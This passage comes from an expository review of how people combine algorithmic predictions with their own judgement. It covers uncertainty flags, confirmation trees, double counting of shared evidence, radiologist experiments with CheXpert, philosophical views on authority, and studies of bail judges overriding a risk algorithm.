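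McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online game with 25 imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and on the applicant's personality type. Participants knew only the job, and the algorithm used only the personality type. Participants made the best decisions with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. These participants did better than people alone, any of the algorithms alone, and people who received recommendations designed to be as accurate as possible.

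The game was a favourable test of the idea because the researchers knew exactly which information each side had. A real company would need records of what its managers decide with and without recommendations. Managers may also start to interpret the lack of a recommendation, for instance as a sign that an applicant is doubtful, and change decisions that the company wanted to leave alone.

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

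Many designers would have a system give no prediction when it is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare this with what they call selective friction, in which the person always sees the prediction but a yellow flag warns her when it is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability. The entropy H is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it has a maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. An agency that withholds or flags every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9 would do so for probabilities between about 32 and 68 percent.

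Such a rule applies the same test to everyone, but it may affect some groups much more than others. A lender has less data on people with short or patchy credit histories, so its model's predictions for them tend to be less certain. If the lender withholds those predictions, a loan officer decides these applications unaided. The applicants wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions and flagging them could both break British discrimination law, but that flagging is legally safer because the officer still has the prediction. They say it is uncertain whether flagging improves decisions.

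In the fact-checking experiment, people judged the uncertain statements about equally well with and without the AI's probability, so withholding a prediction may make little difference to accuracy. If that is also true of loans, fairness is a good reason to show the prediction. But the experiment did not test a warning flag, and a flag could make officers so wary of applicants with thin records that they refuse more of them.

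Entropy is also a poor guide when an agency's threshold is far from 50 percent. If a county investigates every family with at least a 20 percent chance of removal, a family at 50 percent is well above the threshold, while a family at 19 percent is just below it. The entropy rule would send the first family to a reviewer but not the second.

### A second person for disagreements

All these designs use the model's own probability to decide which cases people should review. An agency can instead add review when a person and the AI disagree. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person first judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the two answers agree, the decision is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides the case.

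Let h be the chance that each person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If all three make their mistakes independently, the tree is right with chance:

h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With invented values of h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the tree is right 82.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI. If h is only 0.6, the tree's accuracy falls to 74.4 percent, and the agency would do better to use the AI alone.

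Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks including skin cancer, faked videos and the chance that an offender would be arrested again. They combined judgements that people had already made without AI help, rather than running the tree live. The tree did better than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of about 4.5.

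The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people shown the AI's advice switched to it only 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People shown the AI's advice then kept their correct answer 80 percent of the time, but the second person agreed with the first only 47 percent of the time, because people tend to find the same cases hard as the AI does. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

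The procedure limits only the second review. Someone still has to judge every case, and between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed another person. The results also depend on how accurate that other person is. In the five datasets where the researchers could compare individuals, the least accurate people gained 17 percentage points over AI advice when a highly accurate colleague settled their disagreements. When the colleague was a weak judge, everyone did slightly worse than with AI advice. In a task where people could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, the procedure did worse than some forms of AI advice that came with explanations or a statement of the AI's accuracy.

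Before running the tool, a screener on the hotline would record whether she thought the county should investigate, and a supervisor would see only the calls where the screener and the tool disagreed. If the screener knew that the father had moved out and the tool still recommended an investigation, the supervisor would hear the facts of the call but not the tool's recommendation. The county would also build a record of what its screeners think before the tool influences them.

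### Confident mistakes

Every version of the fourth view leaves some mistakes unseen. If a model gives a wrong score with high confidence, selective automation doesn't send the case to a reviewer. If the first reviewer makes the same mistake as the model, no second reviewer sees the case under the confirmation tree. The invented family whose file contains another man's jail record may receive a high score with no sign of uncertainty.

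Calibration doesn't solve this problem. Peng and colleagues prove that almost any fixed rule for combining two calibrated forecasts into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two forecasters. An invented set of 150 cases illustrates their result:

| Number of cases | Model's probability | Reviewer's probability | Cases with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
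| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The model and the reviewer are both calibrated. The outcome occurs in 90 of the 100 cases to which the model gives a 90 percent probability, and in 20 of the 50 to which it gives 40 percent. If they each predict the outcome whenever they give it a probability above 50 percent, each is right in 120 of the 150 cases. But if the agency follows the model when it gives 90 percent and the reviewer otherwise, the agency is right in only 110. The model's 90 percent forecasts are reliable on average, but the model predicts wrongly in all ten of those cases where the reviewer has doubts.

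The theorem makes an exception for a forecaster who is certain and always right when certain. An agency can therefore safely give most decisions to one party and let the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. For anything more ambitious, the agency needs data on how often each party is right when they disagree. Agarwal and colleagues collected such data in their first stage, before deciding which cases to automate. The theorem is therefore a reason not to choose the cut-offs from the model's probabilities alone.

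Even an agency with good data has to keep checking, because the model, the staff and the cases change. Supporters of the fourth view propose that reviewers audit a random sample of the cases that would normally go through without review. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of such cases are wrong. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose their own cases will look where they already expect trouble.

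Under the review rule, most audits cost more than they gain on the individual case, but what the agency learns from them can make up for the loss. In the example above, 300 audits at 5 units each cost 1,500 units. Suppose the agency learns from them that the recommendation is wrong for 15 percent of families who have recently moved to the county, and that there are 2,000 such families a year. Reviewing all of these families' cases would gain about 6 units per case on average, or more than 12,000 units a year.

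The evidence on audits is indirect, but it suggests that human auditors can miss many of an AI's mistakes. In the confirmation tree, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, more than half of the second people chose the AI's wrong answer. An auditor's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a confident recommendation was right, and where possible an agency should also wait for the outcome. The reference answers can be wrong too. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. An agency that had counted all 20 as the model's mistakes would have sent too many cases to reviewers.

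### Reviewers who lose practice

A reviewer who handles only difficult cases may get worse at her job. Because she no longer sees ordinary families, she may forget what they look like and treat common facts as signs of danger. If she usually sees the model's answer first, she also gets less practice at forming her own. In the invented example, suppose that after some years she corrects 40 percent of wrong recommendations instead of 60, and overturns 8 percent of right ones instead of 4. Review is then worthwhile only when q is above about 22 percent. The agency would respond by sending her fewer cases, which would give her even less practice.

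Research on dividing cases offers little direct evidence for this spiral. Berger and colleagues cite early education studies in which people who leaned on AI learned less, and others in which people benefited from using it occasionally or from trying the problem themselves first. But these studies are about people who get help from AI, not people who see only the hard cases. The fact-checking experiment was too short to settle the question, since the median participant in its first stage finished in 44 minutes.

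Colleagues' habits may also affect whether people check an AI's answers. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. When they could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and this made doing so seem normal, an index of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Making colleagues' checking visible reversed the change. Because the study used no real people, it shows only that over-reliance could grow in this way if people behave as the model assumes.

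Supporters of the fourth view would protect reviewers' skills with blind test cases. The agency would mix some routine cases into each reviewer's work, hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own answer, and later tell her how the case turned out. She would keep seeing ordinary families, and the agency could calculate d and f for her. The seven clinical studies show that this measurement is practical, because their clinicians answered first and the researchers could count which errors each side corrected. Whether regular blind cases keep reviewers in practice is not established by these studies.

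Such tests also need cases with a known answer. A hospital can often get that answer from a biopsy or a later scan. For the hotline, the county could use closed files, but for families it never investigated, it may know only that no child was removed. It could tell a screener what happened in those cases, but not always whether her answer had been right.

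## How to weigh a system that has information the reviewer lacks

Each reviewer has to combine her own evidence with the system's, which she usually can't see. The four views differ on how far she should move from the score. There is a correct answer for a perfect reasoner, and the views are easier to judge against it.

### Multiplying the odds

The calculation is simplest in odds, which divide the chance that something will happen by the chance that it won't. A probability of 40 percent is odds of 40 to 60, or 2/3. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which compares how common the evidence is in cases with the outcome and in cases without it:

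new odds = old odds × P(evidence | outcome) / P(evidence | no outcome)

A model's score already combines the base rate with evidence about the individual. In an invented example, 10 percent of defendants miss their court date, which is odds of 1/9. One man's record is six times as common among those who miss court as among those who attend, so the model gives him odds of 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, or a 40 percent chance of missing court. This already accounts for the fact that most defendants turn up, and a reviewer who lowered the score for that reason would count it twice. Multiplying the odds by 1/9 again would give a chance of about 7 percent.

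She should start from 2/3 and multiply only by the likelihood ratio of what is new. If X stands for the model's inputs and E for her own evidence, the rule is:

odds after review = odds from the score × P(E | outcome, X) / P(E | no outcome, X)

The X means that she has to compare this man with people who have the same record, and not with defendants in general.

Suppose a court officer interviews the defendant, who says he has a steady job, has lived at the same address for years, has the day off for the hearing, and will get a ride there from his sister. Defendants who can say all this miss court much less often than others, and the interview seems to cut the odds to a third. His odds of missing court would then fall from 2/3 (a 40 percent chance) to 2/9 (an 18 percent chance).

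But the model had already lowered his score because of the job and the address in his record, so only the day off and the lift are new. If those two facts cut the odds by a factor of 1.5, the odds become 2/3 ÷ 1.5 = 4/9, a risk of 31 percent. A court that released everyone with a risk below 25 percent would release him on the first calculation but not the second.

Of 100 defendants with his record, 40 will miss court and 60 will attend. Suppose that 8 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 have a day off and a lift to court. Of those 26 people, 8 will miss court, so the correct figure is 31 percent. An agency that recorded such arrangements could count these people, but an officer with one file has to guess the numbers.

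### What the reviewer has to know

To apply the rule, the officer needs to know which inputs the model used. A list helps, as it did in the experiments on feature transparency, but it doesn't show how much a new fact adds. People who have lived at one address for years are more likely to have family nearby, so this man's score already partly reflects the chance that he has someone like his sister. The officer should ask how much a promised lift helps people with long-standing addresses, which is probably less than it helps defendants in general.

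She also needs to know whether the score is calibrated for people like him. Suppose that defendants with steady jobs who score 40 percent miss court only 30 percent of the time, because the model gives employment too little weight. She should then start from odds of 3/7 instead of 2/3, and the day off and the lift bring the risk down to 22 percent. His job should still affect her estimate, even though the model already uses it as an input. Nobody could learn this from the interview, but validators could find it by checking the scores of employed defendants separately. They would then have to pass the result on to her.

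The rule is even harder to use in Allegheny County, because a screener who sees the words "High Risk Protocol" has no probability to multiply. Because the father has moved out, she can conclude that the risk is lower than the tool implies, but she can't tell whether it is low enough to change the decision.

When an officer cannot tell how much of her evidence is new to the model, she can still work out a rough range for the defendant's risk. The risk is 18 percent if everything in the interview was new and 40 percent if nothing was. A court that detains people only above 50 percent would release him in either case, so she doesn't need to find out. If the threshold were 25 percent, the decision would depend on how much was new, and it would be worth calling whoever maintains the model.

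### Counting the same evidence twice

Ignoring overlap can lead to far larger errors than the one in the bail example. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of those who have it and wrongly flag 1 percent of those who don't. A flag from either multiplies the odds by 70, raising the probability from 0.1 to 6.5 percent. If the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence, two flags multiply the odds by 70 twice, raising the probability to 83.1 percent. But if the AI's flag repeats the doctor's reading of the same test, the probability stays at 6.5 percent. Someone who assumes the flags are independent in that case, a mistake called correlation neglect, may start treating a patient who is probably healthy.

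Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of when this mistake makes access to an AI harmful. A person and an AI each draw small, equally useful facts from a common pool and combine them into one estimate of an unknown quantity. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. The person knows how precise both estimates are but treats them as independent.

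Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the precision of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The average squared errors are:

person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

person who sees the AI's estimate: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

If nothing overlaps, λ is zero and the last term disappears. Otherwise, that term measures the loss from overlap, which arises partly because the AI has less to add and partly because the person counts shared facts twice.

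Suppose that the person has six facts, that her prior knowledge is worth another six, and that she already knows two-thirds of whatever the AI uses. With six facts counting as one unit of precision, the formulas give these average squared errors:

| Facts the AI uses | Facts they share | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting twice | Best possible use of both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
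| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the AI has one fact that the reviewer lacks, and a perfect reasoner would benefit slightly from seeing its estimate. The reviewer does slightly worse with it because she counts two of her own facts twice. In the second row, the AI has two new facts, which help her more than the double counting hurts. In the third, the AI has all her facts and three more, so she should simply accept its estimate.

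Withholding the AI's estimate from her is better than showing it when both of these conditions hold:

λ > 1/2 and τ_A < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

If at least half of the AI's evidence is new to the reviewer, showing her its estimate always helps. If more than half is old, a weak AI harms her and a stronger one may help. In the example, the AI starts to help once it uses more than four facts, and it does better without her once it uses about seven. If she already knew more than three-quarters of its evidence, showing her its estimate would never be the best arrangement, and whichever of them had the more precise evidence should decide alone.

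Amin and colleagues also argue that λ tends to stay the same as AI systems improve if they draw on the same sources, because a better system picks up more new facts and more facts people already know in the same proportion. A new kind of data would change λ. If they are right, an agency can't count on a more accurate model to remove the overlap with what its staff know. It could instead train the model to predict what staff miss, or have the display separate what is probably new to them from what they already know.

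This result assumes an idealised reviewer whose only fault is double counting. Real reviewers also misjudge how accurate they and the system are. Nobody has measured λ for a child protection hotline or a bail court. A screener who has never seen the county's records would probably have less information in common with the tool than one who handled the family's last report.

### Chest X-rays with and without AI predictions

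The best evidence on how professionals combine a system's information with their own comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper 2023, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked them to assess chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

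The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays under four conditions: alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The model, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI lacked.

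A radiologist who sees the same patient twice may remember their first answer, so the researchers used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists assessed 15 patients in each condition and never saw a patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then with it. The results were similar across the designs.

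The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists at another hospital. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so this standard can be wrong about a patient. Because the specialists saw the clinical history, the standard may also favour radiologists who saw it.

The AI model CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy by how well the AI and each radiologist ranked patients with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements would have scored 0.88, so those judgements could have improved the AI's predictions.

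When the reviewers saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' standard. Clinical history reduced their average distance from that standard by 4 percent. This gain is small, but it supports the third view's claim that reviewers can have useful information the model lacks.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also improved in cases where they would have been unsure on their own, and got worse where they would have been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not get worse for any range of predictions, because she could give an unhelpful prediction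 no weight.

### Two errors that partly cancel

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds rule to their answers, using the two designs in which the same person assessed a patient with and without the AI:

odds with AI = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

A perfect reasoner has d = b = 1 and adjusts the likelihood ratio for what she has already seen. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.88 and b was only 0.26, so radiologists multiplied the odds by about 1.8 when the AI prediction was strong enough to multiply them by 10. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

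The same version also assumes that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI's prediction too little weight could not explain the results by itself, because a radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction. Her decisions can improve less than they should, but they will not get worse. Treating the two readings as independent can move her in the wrong direction.

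Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition, and that a radiologist estimates one patient's chance at 60 percent, while the AI's estimate is 30 percent. She should probably lower her estimate, because the AI's much lower figure is based on the same shadow on the same X-ray, unless she has a good reason to think that the AI misread the image. If she treated the AI's figure as independent evidence, she would instead raise her estimate to 67 percent, using the weights above, because 30 percent is three times the usual rate.

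The researchers estimate that radiologists moved in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and the AI's predictions made those assessments worse. In another 25 percent, they moved in the right direction without going too far, and those assessments improved a great deal. In the remaining half, they moved in the right direction but may have gone too far, and those assessments got slightly worse on average.

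Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only one of the two errors. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI's figure full weight but still treated it as independent, she would go up to 85 percent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should instead go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This is an extreme form of the selective automation that the fourth view recommends. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

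The experiment only partly fits the theory of Amin and colleagues. In both, overlap between the AI's evidence and the person's own is what makes an informative prediction harmful. But the theory assumes that people weight the AI by its accuracy as if all its evidence were new to them, and the radiologists gave it about a quarter of that weight. The experiment therefore does not show at what point a prediction should be withheld in practice.

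### What later studies found

A newer experiment casts doubt on whether the odds rule best describes people's errors. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI system then told them whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

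Participants hardly changed a near-certain belief when the AI confirmed it, but when the AI contradicted it, they changed it more than they changed beliefs near 50 percent. The odds rule predicts a smaller change for the near-certain belief, because the same likelihood ratio moves a probability of 50 percent much further than one of 95 percent. Two other rules fitted better. In one, people who already agree with the recommendation keep their belief, and the others move part of the way towards the nearest belief that would agree with it.

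The participants were not experts, and they saw a one-line recommendation, while the radiologists saw a probability. So the result doesn't show that the radiologists used one of these other rules, but it is a reason not to treat 0.26 as a general measure of how much people trust AI. Nor does it show how people should reason. The half of the participants who were given details of the AI's accuracy showed the same patterns as the rest, so publishing a model's accuracy may not be enough to teach reviewers how to weigh the model.

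The radiologists' own estimates also enter the calculation, and they can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists across 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1 percent without the AI and 90.6 percent with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for a typical difference between radiologists. This second link was weaker and statistically uncertain when Martin measured confidence in other ways. Neither result shows that training people to judge their own accuracy would help, but an agency could test that inexpensively.

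None of these participants used the AI for long, and people may learn to weigh a system they work with every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year.

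Radiologists may have rejected fewer of the AI's flags because they had learned when it was right. They may also have stopped checking, since the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the period. Patient deaths did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but a rise in missed or wrongly diagnosed clots might be too small to show up in the number of deaths. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the flags that radiologists no longer rejected were correct.

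### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that the judgement of a legal or political authority should replace them. He gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who is supposed to decide it on the reasons each side offers. Raz argues that the parties should not then weigh the ruling against those reasons, because it was meant to take them into account. He calls this pre-emption, and thinks an authority deserves it if people will act on the right reasons more often by following the authority than by judging for themselves. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends the argument to belief. If someone carefully concludes that she is more likely to reach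 the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out herself, Zagzebski argues, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons on that question.

Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of cases and a reviewer in 70 percent. The reviewer follows the model in four cases out of five and her own judgement in the rest. If she is no better than chance at choosing which cases to decide herself, she will be right in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 percent of cases, and the more cases she decides herself, the worse she will do. This is the first view's argument against free overrides, but it fails if she can recognise the cases where she is the better judge.

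In "Experts and Peer Disagreement" (2018) and elsewhere, Jennifer Lackey argues instead that an expert is better understood as an adviser, whose opinion is evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows, even if it usually outweighs the rest. Her main objection to pre-emption is that a person who has set aside her own reasons has no basis for rejecting an outrageous claim. On the hotline, a teacher might describe fresh burns on a child's arms while the tool gives the family a low score because the county has almost no records on them. A screener who let the score replace what she had just heard would have no grounds for sending anyone to investigate.

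A defender of pre-emption can answer that such a score gives the screener a reason to stop treating the tool as an authority on this family. But she would reach that conclusion from what the teacher told her, so she must still give the teacher's report some weight.

This objection applies less to Raz's version, because a ruling replaces only the reasons it was meant to settle. Raz allows the parties to challenge a ruling if, for example, the arbitrator was drunk or important new evidence turns up. In the bail example, the score would replace the defendant's job and address as reasons, but not the sister's offer. The odds rule gives the same result. Once the officer knows the score, any fact the model has used well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so only new facts change the odds. Someone who follows Lackey and counts each piece of evidence once will also reach 31 percent. The two positions can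 therefore agree on the number when the reviewer knows what a good model has used.

Both approaches are harder to apply to an opaque model with a good record, because a reviewer who accepts pre-emption doesn't know which of her reasons the score has replaced, and one who wants to weigh all the evidence doesn't know how much her reasons still add. The reviewer still has to choose a policy, and Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure how much that choice could matter. They compare the result of always following whichever party is better on average with the result of choosing perfectly between the two in every case. The difference is the most that weighing both could gain. In a similar comparison for the radiologists, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the statistical combination scored 0.88, but radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did not, on average, achieve that gain.

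Lackey's position therefore better describes what a perfect reasoner would believe. But an agency shouldn't necessarily tell its staff to weigh everything, because people who try may count the same facts twice. If an opaque model has done well on similar cases, a reviewer will probably do better to treat its score as replacing anything that could plausibly be in the records, and to depart from it only for a fact that is clearly new and important. The teacher's account of the burns would justify departing from the score, unlike a general impression that the family seems settled.

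This policy relies on the model's record, and *computational reliabilism*, a recent view in philosophy, explains why that can be reasonable. On this view, a person may be justified in accepting a computer's output if the process behind it is reliable, even if she cannot follow the steps. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply this idea to a person and an AI working together in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They argue that if the pair has done better in the past than either did alone, this is some evidence that the pair's answers are reliable. Other evidence includes whether the task is valid, whether results stay stable when the system changes, and whether the people involved are competent. A patient or manager who took no part in the decision could use such evidence to judge whether to accept it.

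The account suits an opaque model better than a demand for reasons does, but it doesn't address the question the officer faces at the interview. Ferrario and colleagues describe how reliable a process is over many cases, and they accept that past results don't settle whom a decision-maker should follow in the case before her. They also warn that good overall results can hide failures in a subgroup. The model's record can therefore justify starting from 40 percent if it covers people like this defendant, but it contains nothing about how much weight his sister's offer deserves. It also doesn't show whether the 31 percent that the officer reaches after the interview is reliable, because that figure comes from the model and the officer together. The court can learn how reliable such figures are only by keeping a record of the scores its officers have changed.

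## Whether overrides correct a model's errors or add new ones

Several research teams have used records from courts and child protection agencies to test whether people improve on a model when they override it. The most detailed of these studies, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), examined bail judges, who decide whether a defendant stays in jail until the case ends. It found that 90 percent of the judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

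### Judges compared with the algorithm they overrode

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. Judges released 54 percent of those defendants anyway, and they detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing.

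A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees with it about who is risky. But she may also agree with its ranking and simply want to release more people. More of them will then miss court, which reflects her views about liberty and not poor judgement of risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at an equal release rate. They asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as she did, starting with the lowest scores:

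effect of a judge's discretion = her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at her release rate

Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends, and the misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who commit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of those 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5 percent. If the algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, and 12 of them would have committed misconduct, its rate is 15 percent. Both release the same number of people, so the extra 2.5 percentage points must come from the judge's choice of whom to release.

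The algorithm's rate is hard to measure because the judge jailed some of the 80 defendants it would have released, so they had no chance to miss court. To estimate it, the researchers used the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people at every score. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show roughly how that whole group behaves when free, including people like those whom stricter judges detained.

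Few judges released everyone in a group, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a straight line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for many cut-off scores. The results depend on the line continuing as they assumed. But when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

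On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The researchers also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. Both figures come from the 2023 version. In the abstract of the published article, Angelova and colleagues give the same 90 and 10 percent but write only that "most" judges' overrides were no better than random.

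The judges did poorly at choosing whom to detain. Among the people they released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, while the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. Taken literally, these figures mean that the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. The gap is within the margin of error, so the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges, who kept one defendant in six in jail, would have done no better than choosing at random.

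The differences between judges were not just luck. If a judge's misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was on average about 0.7 points above in the second half.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show exactly which ones beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore split the judges into a weaker group, made up of judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a better group of everyone else.

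The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but experience, sex, race, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in. A court could not have improved its decisions by letting only senior judges override the algorithm.

Both groups of judges also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. As in the studies Dawes described, the researchers built a formula for each group that imitated its decisions from those inputs alone, and the two formulas performed almost equally well. The better judges outperformed their formula, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The groups therefore probably differed in how they used private information.

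The judges' reports contained many facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and comments from a court officer. The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones on people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

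The groups also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, the weaker judges required money bail 10 percentage points more often, while the better judges were more likely to require supervision or impose conditions about drugs and alcohol. This complicates the comparison with the algorithm, because some of the better judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release may be the effect of the conditions they set. If supervision helps people turn up for court, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she predicts no better than anyone else.

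In the clearest example of harmful overrides, judges released fewer people after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been accused of murder, rape or another serious violent crime. Such crimes are rare, and a different judge had usually released the accused person, so the case gave judges almost no information about the next defendant. Yet their release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, with no detectable change among the better judges. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, so the judges had jailed more people without making the releases noticeably safer.

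### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge might release a risky defendant because he looks after a sick parent. If so, a higher misconduct rate among the defendants she releases would reflect her priorities, and it would be unfair to call it an error. The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have acted on reasons like this anyway.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the weaker judges only seemed worse because they had different priorities, such as caring more about violence than about missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed dates, only new arrests, or only violent ones. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

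The researchers compared how often each judge released white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm, and these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy to treat the races more equally.

Judges might also have favoured certain groups, such as the young or those facing minor charges. A judge who released more young people on principle could look inaccurate overall but still rank young people correctly against one another. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

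These tests make it unlikely that other aims explain most of the gap, but they can't detect a preference based on something missing from the records, such as the sick parent. They also cover only one court. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, a Courthouse News report on research by Ashesh Rambachan, gives an estimate that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes about risk. This is compatible with the 90 percent because it is a minimum and counts judges who misread defendants' known characteristics, not judges who do worse than an algorithm.

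### Screeners who saw wrong scores

The bail judges overrode an algorithm that was working as intended. A fault in the first version of Allegheny County's screening tool provided evidence about a malfunctioning one. Some of the tool's queries for a family's records wrongly returned zero, so the model calculated scores as if parts of the family's history did not exist. The county found the fault only after staff had been using the tool for some time. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores that screeners had seen.

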